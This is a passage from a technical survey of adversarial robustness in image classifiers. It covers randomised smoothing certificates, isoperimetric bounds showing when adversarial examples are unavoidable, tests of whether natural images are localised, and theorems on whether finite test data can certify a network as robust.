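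R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The proof looks for the worst possible f. Fix a perturbation of length t. Among all classifiers that give the noisy copies of x the top label with probability p, the one that gives this label least often after the perturbation has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. For that classifier, the probability of the top label falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ),

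which stays above ½ as long as t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). No other f can do worse, so the guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. It is also the best possible without further information, because the worst-case classifier does change its label just beyond R.

The method only has to estimate p, which doesn't require finding an adversarial example of f. If f has a flat boundary, g is identical to f and R is the exact distance from x to the boundary. If that distance is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, about 2.3% of noisy copies fall on the other side, in any dimension. With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of η = 0.001, a typical estimate certifies a radius of about 0.48. Randomised smoothing therefore measures distance best for the flat boundary on which Sutton and colleagues base their criticism.

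The two results are compatible because they use very different amounts of noise. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 has a length of about 14 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 97 for an image with 150,528 values, far longer than the perturbations it is used to certify against. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random perturbations drown out the small adversarial ones.

The number of samples needed to certify a radius R depends on the ratio R/σ. Even if f gives all 10,000 noisy copies the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.2σ, and Cohen and colleagues estimate that certifying 4σ takes roughly 100,000 samples. This calculation does not involve the dimension n, but if σ had to shrink like 1/√n to keep the length of the noise fixed, certifying a fixed radius would take exponentially many samples in n, as Sutton and colleagues warn. The disagreement is therefore about whether a classifier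 can still recognise images under a fixed amount of noise per pixel as the resolution rises. Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images can tolerate even more noise per pixel, since noise hides small details before large shapes.

The criticism does apply to anyone who reads the certificate as a guarantee about f. Suppose f gives the wrong label only within a slab 0.001 thick at a distance of 0.01 from x. With σ = 0.25, noise lands in the slab about 0.16% of the time. Because g averages over the noise, the slab barely affects it, and its true certified radius is about 0.74. A perturbation of just over 0.01 still changes f's label.

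The experiments on training with noise do not test randomised smoothing. Sutton and colleagues classified each test image once, without noise, whereas smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. Cohen and colleagues also train the classifier f on noisy images, because it might not label them correctly if it were trained only on clean ones. Both methods lose accuracy when the noise is heavy.

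### Randomised smoothing in 2025 and 2026

Randomised smoothing remains one of the leading certified defences. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) states that it and networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant give the best current results against Euclidean perturbations. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) used it as a standard defence for comparison, with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 samples per CIFAR-10 image.

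Randomized smoothing has become more accurate since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for a newer version that uses a diffusion model to remove much of the noise before classifying. The table shows the share of test images that this version correctly classifies and certifies at each radius.

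| Images and noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy. The first row contains a zero because the sample limit caps the radius at 3.2σ, which is 0.8 there. Sun and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image, which does better at most radii than earlier methods of this kind. But in their CIFAR-10 results, a single σ of 0.5 certifies more images than their method does at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25.

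Even the better certificates cover only small perturbations. In an image with 150,528 values, a radius of 0.5 allows all the values to change together by only 0.0013 each, a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The change of 0.007 per value that made the classifier label the panda a gibbon would have a length of about 2.7 at this resolution.

Critics of smoothing mostly object to the amount of computation and the small chance of a false certificate. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a competing Lipschitz network, calls even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% unacceptable where security is critical. It also calls the thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image prohibitive. Sun and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) raises the same two objections and points out that a Lipschitz network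 gives its guarantee after a single pass.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared smoothing and Lipschitz certificates on the same Lipschitz network, which labels every pixel of an image. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to do better than the Lipschitz certificate, and at equal robustness it was about 2,000 times slower. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes smoothing nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a locally linear approximation of the network. It also certifies more images than standard smoothing.

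## Which data escape the vulnerability bounds, and are real images among them?

Several papers prove that every classifier of certain data has adversarial examples, whatever the shape of its decision boundary. The proofs work only for data that spread over most of the available space. Images are far more confined, so the proofs don't cover them, but networks trained on images are still vulnerable.

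### How a few errors come close to every point

An isoperimetric inequality gives the least amount by which a set must grow when one adds every point within a distance s of it. Among all sets that cover half of the unit sphere, the half-sphere grows least, and even its expansion covers at least

1 − √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)s²/2)

of the surface. In 500 dimensions this is 94.8% for s = 0.1 and 99.997% for s = 0.2. Any region that covers half of the sphere is therefore a short step away from nearly every point.

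In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to a classifier's errors. Their data lie on two concentric spheres, one class at radius 1 and the other at 1.3. If a classifier mislabels a share q of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − q)/√n. Of all error sets with a given area, a cap is furthest on average from the rest of the sphere, and in high dimension even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, near which most of the area lies. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the average distance is at most about 0.10. To double this bound, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 600,000.

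Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and measured distances close to this limit, the largest that the error rates allowed. In a separate run, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and the two spheres can be classified perfectly, with a margin of 0.15. One of the designs, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect boundary from an unlimited supply of training points. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the distances between points to construct a robust classifier for the same data. In high dimension, two points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and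 two outer points 1.84. Linking every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore joins the inner sphere into one group and leaves the outer points isolated. Labelling by nearest neighbour fails, because an outer point's nearest neighbours lie on the inner sphere.

Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether real data obey a similar limit. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they looked for an error set that contains 1% of the images but stays far from the rest. They found a half-space along the direction of greatest variance that was, on average, 6.59 away from the images. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would thus allow errors about five times as far away as the network's, at a similar error rate.

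### A bound for every classifier, with a density constant

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* drops the requirement that the classifier make errors. Let images be points in the cube [0, 1]^n, and let the density of class A be at most C times the uniform density on the cube. Suppose the classifier gives the label A to at most half of the cube. Then a random member of class A is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance t, with probability at least

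1 − C exp(−πt²)/(2πt).

(The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but its proof yields π, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out.)

The proof relates the cube to normally distributed data, for which an exact inequality is known. Applying Φ to each coordinate of a standard normal vector gives a uniform distribution on the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π). For normal data, half-spaces grow least among sets of equal probability, and a half-space with probability 1/2 grows to probability Φ(s) when expanded by a distance s. The part of the cube not labelled A has volume at least 1/2, so its expansion by t has volume at least Φ(√(2π) t). Safe members of class A must lie outside this expansion, in a volume of at most exp(−πt²)/(2πt). Multiplying this volume by the highest density gives the bound.

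With C = 1 and t = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is misclassified or vulnerable, whatever the dimension. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over an image with 150,528 values changes each value by only 0.0026.

The condition on the classifier is mild, because at most one label can fill more than half of the cube. The theorem of Tyukin, Higham and Gorban requires another label to lie close to every point on the surface of a ball around the class, which is a much stronger condition. But the theorem's density condition is local, so a class that fills a small ball uniformly satisfies it with C = 1, even though the class's density relative to the whole space is exponentially large.

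The cube bound tolerates very little confinement of this kind. With t = 10 it allows C up to about 10¹³⁸, but in 150,528 dimensions, a class that is uniform in a smaller cube with sides of 0.998 already has about that density. For a class in a cube with sides of 1/2, the bound is uninformative until t reaches 0.47√n, almost the length of that cube's diagonal.

The local theorem also allows C to grow faster with n. For a perturbation of 5% of the ball's radius, it works if C grows more slowly than 1.053^n. For a perturbation of 5% of a random point's typical distance from the cube's centre, the cube theorem works only if C grows more slowly than about 1.0007^n. This limit is lower because the cube theorem has to cover a flat boundary through the middle of the data, which is harder to reach than a boundary that surrounds the class.

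*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the isoperimetric approach to a particular architecture, convolutional networks with random weights.

### Images from a generative model

Data confined to a surface of lower dimension have no density in pixel space, so the cube theorem cannot apply to them. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid the problem by assuming that a generative model g produces the images. The model turns a standard normal vector z with d coordinates, called latent variables, into an image g(z). If z moves by a distance s, the image moves by at most Ls. When no label covers more than half of the images, the classifier's label changes within distance t for a share of at least

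1 − √(π/2) exp(−t²/(2L²))

of the images. The proof applies the isoperimetric inequality for normal data to the latent variables and uses L to carry the distances over to the images.

With t = 2L, the share is at least 83%. If we rescale the images so that their typical length is about √d, and L is then 1, a perturbation of length 2 is 20% of the typical length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The formula does not include the number of pixels.

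Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound for two image collections, using generative models with d = 100. On CIFAR-10, the bound implies that perturbations of 10% of an image's length are enough to change any classifier's label for at least a quarter of the images. In tests, 0.02% was enough for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the bound was 36%, but 1.4% was enough for even the most robust network. The bound may therefore be correct but explain little of these networks' weakness, because they fail at perturbations 25 to 500 times smaller.

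A smooth generator also rules out the simplest way to be robust, which is to have a gap between the classes. If g has no jumps, moving z steadily from a cat's value to a dog's produces images at every stage between them. Fawzi and colleagues prove a more general bound that permits jumps and becomes weaker as they get larger.

These proofs apply equally to a neural network and to a person who labels images. If images satisfied the assumptions with a large enough d or a small enough C, people would be vulnerable to small perturbations too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust, natural images cannot come from a smooth generative model with many latent variables.

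### Localised distributions

Pal and colleagues turned this observation into a condition on the data. A class is localised at rate λ if some set holds at least 1 − η of its probability and has volume at most exp(−λn), up to a constant factor. They proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised relative to its decision region.

Localisation makes the density bounds vacuous by simple arithmetic. Fitting a probability of 1 − η into a volume of exp(−λn) requires a density of at least (1 − η)exp(λn) somewhere, so C grows exponentially. In the cube bound, the term C exp(−πt²) is then at least (1 − η)exp(λn − πt²), which is small only if

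t > √(λn/π).

This corresponds to a root-mean-square change of √(λ/π) per coordinate, which is 0.06 for λ = 0.01, 0.18 for λ = 0.1 and 0.56 for λ = 1. The last value is more than half the full range from black to white.

Several classes may be localised on the same small set, so Pal and colleagues also define strong localisation. Each class k must have its own set S_k that holds at least 1 − η of its probability, with at most β of that probability within 2t of the other classes' sets. They prove that a classifier then has a robust error of at most η + β under perturbations of size t if it assigns label k to every point that is within t of S_k but not within t of any other class's set.

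One example shows how such data escape the earlier theorems. On the unit sphere, the points of the first class lie within distance 0.1 of a fixed point P, and their distances from P are uniformly distributed. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is infinite at P, so the sphere version of the density bound is vacuous. The obvious classifier separates the classes at distance 0.1 from P. A perturbation of 0.01 can change the label of only the outermost tenth of the first class and, in high dimension, almost none of the second, so the robust error is about 5%.

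Robustness does not require a low intrinsic dimension either. In another example, two classes fill thin slabs of the cube [−1, 1]^n, one with |x₁| ≤ w/2 and the other with |x₂| ≤ w/2. Each class varies in all n dimensions, and the slabs intersect. Pal and colleagues give a classifier whose robust error is at most w/2 + 2t for any n. This bound is 10.5% when w = 0.01 and t = 0.05.

### Are natural images localised?

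Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in June 2026 on three collections of colour images. VegSeed shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 shows 30 dishes, and ResynthDB contains the output of ten image generators, where the task is to tell which generator made the image. For each class they found the principal directions, in which the images vary most to least, and the smallest box along these directions that contains every image. They then calculated

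λ = −log(volume of the box)/n.

Here λ is minus the average logarithm of the box's side lengths, so λ = 0.8 means the sides have a geometric mean of 0.45. The table gives the averages over classes and the values for a box around the whole collection.

| Images | One class, 32 × 32 | Whole collection, 32 × 32 | One class, 96 × 96 | Whole collection, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 0.43 | 2.91 | 2.31 |
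| Food-30 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.17 | 2.70 | 2.46 |

The cube bound is useless even at the smallest class average, λ = 0.80. At that value, it guarantees adversarial examples only for root-mean-square changes above 0.5 per value, while successful attacks on the networks in the study needed changes of about 0.03 or less.

A weakness of the method is that it needs more than n images, because with fewer the n-dimensional box has zero volume. At 96 by 96 pixels n is 27,648, but VegSeed has only 300 images per class. The researchers made about 100 variants of each VegSeed image by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, and fewer variants for the other collections. When a data set has barely more points than dimensions, it looks flatter than the distribution it came from. For independent normal data, using 30,000 points would inflate λ by about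 0.4 in 27,648 dimensions and by only 0.03 in 3,072. Variants of 300 photographs are far from independent, so the distortion could be larger.

It is therefore more certain that λ is well above zero than that it grows with resolution. The cube bound is informative for a mean square change of 10⁻⁴ only if λ is below about 0.0003, and no plausible correction brings it that low, so natural images almost certainly escape this bound.

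Whether the image classes are also strongly localised is a separate question. The box around the whole collection is itself tiny because neighbouring pixels are nearly the same in every photograph, so much of the localisation is common to all classes. Each class's box is still exponentially smaller than the common one, but the volumes do not show how far apart the classes are or how much they overlap. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider strong localisation generally intractable to test for real images.

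### Does vulnerability grow with resolution?

The same study measured attacks on the same pictures at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. The researchers trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four architectures, four training or defence methods, four resolutions and three image collections. For each network, they recorded the mean square change per value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the results for the most robust network at each resolution, converted into the root-mean-square change per value and the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

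| Images | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | Length, 64 × 64 | Length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.026 | 0.0066 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.018 | 0.0075 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0084 | 0.0018 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

The researchers conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the dimension rises. This is true if the change is measured per value, since the mean square change fell by a factor of about 6 to 23. But the Euclidean length of the change rose in all three collections.

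The change per value is the better measure here. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* compares a set of images with an enlarged copy in which a b × b block of identical pixels replaces each pixel. Every image's length grows by a factor of b, and so does the smallest perturbation that can fool every classifier on a given share of images. The change per value therefore stays the same if the difficulty does. From 64 to 400 pixels a side, the perturbation's length would then grow 6.25 times, but in the experiments it grew only 1.3 to 2.7 times.

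The proof of that result also shows that the higher dimension does not make the loss of robustness inevitable. To classify an image of 256 by 256 pixels, one could average each 4 × 4 block and pass the result to the network for 64 by 64. Averaging reduces the length of any perturbation by a factor of at least 4. On VegSeed, the smaller network's 90% mark was 2.9, meaning that on a tenth of the images it withstood most attacks shorter than that. If the averaged images closely resemble those on which the smaller network was trained, the combined classifier would reach the same mark only at about 11.5, compared with 3.8 for the best network trained directly at 256 by 256. The combined classifier would lose some accuracy on unaltered images, because accuracy was typically lower at low resolution.

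Earlier experiments with enlarged MNIST digits also suggest that training affects vulnerability. Ordinary training produced classifiers that were more vulnerable at higher resolution. With adversarial training, each doubling of the resolution doubled the perturbation needed to fool the classifier, as the theorem predicts. Digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels were also much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* attributes this difference to the greater variety of the photographs, since the dimension is almost the same.

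Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry, the data or the networks. They also studied targeted attacks, which force a label of the attacker's choice. Averaged over target labels, these needed 2.3 to 3.9 times the mean square change of ordinary attacks on 400 by 400 images. They prove that this ratio tends to 1 in high dimension if a density constant is bounded, but their own localisation test makes that condition implausible.

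### The choice of norm

If a perturbation's maximum norm is limited to s, meaning that no value changes by more than s, its Euclidean length can be as large as s√n. Putting t = s√n into the cube bound does not give a valid guarantee for this kind of attack, because a Euclidean perturbation of that length can change a few values by much more than s.

Suppose images have n = 3,072 independent values, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an attack can change each value by at most s = 0.01. If the classifier tests whether the first value exceeds 1/2, an attack can change the label of only 2% of the images. If it tests whether the average of all the values exceeds 1/2, an attack can change the label of about 94%. A Euclidean attack of length s√n, or 0.55, could change the label of every image in the first case. Under the maximum norm, high dimension therefore makes a classifier vulnerable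 only if the classifier combines many values.

The isoperimetric bound for the maximum norm is weak, but it is stronger when a label covers little of the cube. With 1,000 labels, at least one covers no more than a thousandth of the cube. If a class is uniformly distributed over such a region, the bound guarantees that at least 8% of it is vulnerable for s = 0.01 and at least 58% for s = 0.1, in any dimension.

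For attacks that change only k values, by any amount, *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* gives a probability of at least 1 − 2C exp(−k²/n). With C = 1, changing 128 of 3,072 values is enough for 99% of a class, as is changing 893 of 150,528 (0.6%) at the higher resolution. For localised data, C is again exponentially large, and since k cannot exceed n, the bound gives no guarantee once C grows faster than e^n.

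### Measuring intrinsic dimension by separability

The stochastic separation theorems predict how often two random points are inseparable in a given dimension. Conversely, one can infer the dimension of a dataset from how often its points are inseparable. Grechuk and colleagues credit Bac and Zinovyev (2020) with a family of estimators based on separability.

We can compare the data with points distributed uniformly on a sphere. We first centre and whiten the data, scale every point to length 1, and compute the share of pairs that are inseparable at threshold α. We then find the dimension n at which uniformly distributed points would have the same share. For uniform points, this share equals the share of the sphere cut off by a hyperplane at distance α from the centre, so the earlier formula for a corrector's coverage gives it for every n.

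For example, if one pair in 10,000 is inseparable at α = 0.8, the data behave like points in about 15 dimensions, even if each record has 3,072 attributes. This estimate depends on how close together the points are, so it can detect that the data lie on a curved surface, which a count of high-variance directions cannot do.

The sample size limits how high a dimension this method can measure. Ten thousand points form about 10⁸ ordered pairs. At α = 0.8, the expected number of inseparable pairs falls to about one when the dimension reaches 32, and in higher dimensions the count is usually zero. Lowering α to 0.5 extends the range to about 110 dimensions. Different thresholds may give different dimension estimates for the same data, which is a sign that the data do not resemble points on a sphere of any dimension.

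The separation guarantees shrink with the dimension. For points uniform in a ball, with α = 1 and a 1% failure probability, they allow a fully separable set of 26 points in 15 dimensions and more than 10⁴⁶¹ points in 3,072 dimensions.

Data with a low intrinsic dimension lack the density that the cube theorem needs. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* suggests restoring it by adding a little random noise to every pixel, but the resulting density is too high for the theorem's bound to be useful. Suppose the data fill a k-dimensional face of the cube and the noise spreads each remaining coordinate over a width of 0.02. Then C is 50^(n−k), and if k is much smaller than n, the bound is informative only for perturbations longer than the cube's diagonal.

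The generative bound still holds when there are few latent variables, but the adversarial perturbation it guarantees is larger relative to the image's length. A low intrinsic dimension therefore weakens every guarantee of vulnerability. But an attacker can still move an image off the surface on which the data lie, and Haldar and colleagues found that ordinary training leaves networks vulnerable to perturbations that do this.

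### What a sample can reveal

No sample of realistic size can establish a density constant without further assumptions. For example, a distribution could consist entirely of 10¹⁴ fixed points that were drawn uniformly from the cube. These points have zero volume, so the density constant is infinite. But a million draws from them have only about a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat, and if there is no repeat, they look exactly like draws from the uniform distribution, for which C = 1.

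Estimates of how fast sets expand have a similar limit. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes methods that use such estimates to calculate the greatest robustness any classifier of a data set could have. Researchers can search for an error set that stays far from most images, as Gilmer and colleagues did with their half-space, and can confirm the result on new images. But a search cannot prove that no better set exists, so it is more reliable for showing that a level of robustness is possible than for showing that a higher level is impossible.

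Heavy tails are easier to rule out in pixel space, where no image vector can be longer than √n. Whitening can bring them back because it divides each direction by its standard deviation. If almost all images have nearly the same value in some direction, that standard deviation is small, and dividing by it moves the rare exceptions far from the centre. We can measure the longest vectors in a sample of M images, but the sample gives little information about exceptions rarer than one in M.

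Whitening with few data causes a worse problem, because it can make any data look separable. If M points in general position have at least M − 1 coordinates, then centring and whitening them in the M − 1 directions that the sample spans gives every point squared length M − 1 and every pair inner product −1. The points are then Fisher separable for every positive α, whatever distribution they came from. The 300 images of a VegSeed class would all be separable after this whitening at any of the study's resolutions.

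Some of the distortion remains when M is somewhat larger than n. For normal data with M = 30,000 and n = 27,648, the squared whitened length of a new point is on average about 13 times that of the points used to estimate the covariance matrix. The new point would almost certainly fall outside a box fitted to those points, as in the localisation test. A fair check therefore requires estimating the mean and covariance on one part of the data and testing lengths, separability and boxes on another.

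These checks are much easier in a network's feature space. For example, the pedestrian detector's signals varied mainly in a few dozen directions at most, and there were 114,000 correct detections for estimating them. But a bound in feature space, like the theorem in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, does not by itself apply to altered images.

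## Can success on finite data certify a classifier as robust?

A network can label every training and test point correctly and still have no margin at nearly half of them. Counting errors cannot reveal this, because a robust network of the same design may give the same answers on the same data. Checking robustness at each point is a much better test, but it can only put an upper bound on how often the network will fail on new inputs, not rule out failure.

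### The theorem

Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, prove this for a large family of artificial distributions. Their networks have n inputs, at least 2n neurons in the first hidden layer, ReLU or similar activations, and a final threshold that turns a score into the label 0 or 1. Choose any t between 0 and (1 − 1/√n)/2. There are then infinitely many distributions in which points with different labels are at least 2t apart and the following holds for M independent points, counting training and test data together:

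1. Some network f of this design labels all M points correctly. Yet for any q between 0 and 1/2, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2q²M), at least (1/2 − q)M of the points (rounded down) have adversarial examples at every scale, however small.
2. Another network g of the same design also labels all M points correctly, and no perturbation shorter than t changes its answer at any of them.
3. On certain other distributions, g is correct everywhere and robust at all M observed points with probability (1 − k/2^(n+1))^M, but a new point has probability k/2^(n+1) of having adversarial examples at every scale. Here k is a whole number that depends on the distribution.

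With M = 10,000 and q = 0.02, f is unstable on at least 4,800 points with probability 99.97%. The gap between the classes can be wide, since in 100 dimensions t can take any value up to 0.45 for data points of length 1.

### Data on the boundary

The proof starts with a cube inside the unit sphere whose corners touch the sphere. Every coordinate of a corner is 1/√n or −1/√n, so there are 2^n corners. The corners have label 1 and share half of the probability equally. The points with label 0 have the other half. They lie on the part of the sphere outside a larger cube, whose faces are 2t further from the centre, and can be distributed there in any way.

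The network f returns 1 when every coordinate of the input is between −1/√n and 1/√n. This takes two neurons per coordinate, one for each face of the cube. All the corners satisfy the condition and all the points with label 0 violate it, so f makes no errors. But each corner lies on the decision boundary, and moving any of its coordinates outwards by any amount changes f's output.

The network g uses a cube whose faces are t further out, halfway between the other two cubes, so every data point is at least t from the boundary.

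The two networks agree on every input that the distribution can produce, so even an infinite supply of ordinary test data would not distinguish them. The problem in the first two parts of the theorem is therefore what the test measures. The figure of nearly half reflects the share of data at the corners. If the corners had 90% of the probability, f would be unstable on about 90% of the data.

A robust classifier exists for these data even in high dimension, as g shows. The earlier vulnerability theorems do not rule this out, because the class at the corners occupies no volume and so violates their density conditions.

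### Why small weights and a wide gap do not help

With ReLU activations, the score that f compares with its threshold is

−κ × [max(|x₁| − 1/√n, 0) + … + max(|xₙ| − 1/√n, 0)],

and the label is 1 when the score is at least 0. The constant κ can be any positive number. Reducing it shrinks the weights and biases of the network without changing any label, so f can have parameters as small as one likes. The network g can have the same weights, with biases that differ from those of f by only κt. A penalty on large parameters therefore gives no reason to prefer g. It even slightly favours f, whose biases are smaller.

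Reducing κ also makes the Lipschitz constant of the score as small as desired. This does not make f robust, because even a tiny change in the score can cross the threshold and change the label. A small Lipschitz constant guarantees a margin only where the score is far from the threshold, and f's score is exactly 0 at every corner. Certificates from Lipschitz networks would therefore not cover f at the corners.

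A wide gap between the classes does not help either, because the boundaries of both f and g lie inside the gap or at its edge, and all such boundaries give the same error count.

### Why random noise is harmful here

At a corner of the cube, a small random perturbation leaves the label of f unchanged only if it moves all n coordinates inwards, which happens with probability 1/2^n, or about one in a million for n = 20. By the union bound, a single random perturbation changes the labels of all m given corner points with probability at least 1 − m/2^n, which is 99.5% for 4,800 points in 20 dimensions.

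Sutton and colleagues found that harmful random perturbations are extremely rare, but their result requires a margin. At a flat boundary with no margin, noise of any size changes the label half the time. At a corner of the cube in the example, noise changes the label almost every time, because n faces meet there and crossing any one of them is enough.

Moving the faces of f outwards by a tiny distance m restores the usual behaviour by giving the corners a margin of m. In 100 dimensions, noise from a ball of radius 2m then changes the label at a corner with probability below 0.00003. This follows from summing the earlier bound for a flat boundary over the 100 nearby faces.

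Bastounis and colleagues use the word "undetectability" in their theorem's title, but f's vulnerability is undetectable only by tests that count errors on unaltered inputs. Adding a little noise to a single corner point would almost certainly expose it. If the margin were tiny instead of zero, exposing it would usually take a deliberate attack or much larger noise.

### Robust at every tested point

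Now suppose engineers check g with a perfect verifier, which finds the exact margin at each of the M points. The third part of the theorem shows how g can pass this check and still fail later. If k of the 2^n corners are moved outwards to the corners of the cube that g uses, the network still labels them correctly, but its margin there is zero. Each moved corner has probability 1/2^(n+1), so a new point is one of them with probability k/2^(n+1). The check misses the problem if none of the M points is a moved corner.

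The table gives three examples. In the last one, k is about 2.5 × 10²⁶, chosen to make the failure rate one in 10,000.

| Case | Chance that a new point is unstable | Chance that 10,000 tested points are all robust | Points needed to find an unstable one with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 20, k = 1 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.5% | 9.7 million |
| n = 100, k = 1 | 3.9 × 10⁻³¹ | almost 100% | 1.2 × 10³¹ |
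| n = 100, k ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 37% | 46,000 |

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that minimising the risk requires certifying the model on data sets exponentially large in n. The last two rows show that the required size depends on the failure rate. With one bad corner in 100 dimensions, the data set has to be astronomically large because the failure is so rare. A system receiving a billion random inputs per second would meet the bad corner about once in 80 trillion years, so no one needs to guard against it.

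One bad corner in 20 dimensions is a more realistic concern. A system with a million inputs a day would encounter it about every two days, and ordinary sensor noise would then almost certainly change the label. That could be acceptable in a photo library but not in a vehicle, where a wrong label could do more harm.

These probabilities don't matter if an attacker can choose which input to alter, since one bad corner is enough. The attacker could try all of the roughly one million corners in 20 dimensions, but in 100 dimensions that is impossible, and the attacker would need some knowledge of the network or the data.

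Because of separation in high dimension, it is also only weak evidence about a changed model's answers on other inputs if its answers stay the same at every point in a finite validation set.

### What a finite sample can guarantee

A finite sample can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If M fresh, independent points are all robust, then with confidence 1 − η the probability that a new point is not robust is below log(1/η)/M. For 10,000 points and η = 0.05, this is 0.03%. The bound is the same in every dimension, but it holds only if the points were not used to train or select the network.

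Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, extend this idea to many robustness claims at once. For each sampled image, they record the network's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest adversarial example that an attack or a verifier finds. They consider every claim of the form "answers with at least this confidence withstand perturbations of at least this size". With 989,534 images, there is at least a 99% probability that every claim without a counterexample in the sample fails for fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs. For a failure rate of one in 400, 31,635 images are enough. Testing a single claim fixed in advance would take only about 46,000 images for the one-in-10,000 rate.

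In 211 of 230 trials with networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, results on separate test images agreed with the guarantees. The samples were imperfect because the validation set was too small, and the researchers had to add noise to its images to create enough. They also prove that if the sampled distribution and the real one differ by at most Λ in the probability of any event, the guarantee's tolerated failure rate rises by Λ. A difference of one percentage point would raise a rate of one in 10,000 to about one in 100.

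The strength of the result also depends on how robustness is measured. If an attack misses the nearest adversarial example, the guarantee covers only that attack. *PROSAC* (2024) also provides a guarantee only for a given attack, using a statistical test on a calibration set to limit the probability of wrongly declaring that the risk from that attack is below a chosen level.

### Does training find the unstable network?

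The theorem proves that f exists, but not that any training method would produce it. The data are also contrived, since half of them lie exactly at the corners of a cube and the boundary of f passes through each of those points.

Another objection is that the theorem covers losses that compare only the final label with the true one, whereas networks normally learn from the score. Under the usual logistic loss, a point whose score is exactly at the threshold contributes log 2, or about 0.69, so f is far from optimal. A network could combine a low logistic loss with a tiny margin only if its score rose steeply near the data, which requires large weights. A penalty on large weights therefore favours robustness in this setting, unlike in the theorem. The theorem supports the case against judging networks by their error rate more than it explains what training does.

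In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study training directly. Their data fall into K clusters whose centres are perpendicular vectors of length √n, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A two-layer network could dedicate neurons to each cluster and tolerate perturbations of order √n. They prove that gradient descent instead gives each neuron an average of the centres in one class. The resulting network labels new points almost perfectly, but perturbations of order √(n/K) can make it misclassify them.

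If the labels identify each point's cluster and not just its class, gradient descent finds a network that tolerates perturbations of order √n, where n is the dimension. The proof requires n to be at least of order K¹⁰ for K clusters, which is ten billion for ten clusters. Networks trained on the finer labels were also more robust than those trained on two classes in experiments with far fewer dimensions, including one that merged CIFAR-10's ten original classes into two.

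A larger network does not necessarily solve the problem. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* excludes clustered data, but *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result that includes it and holds for two-layer networks of any width.

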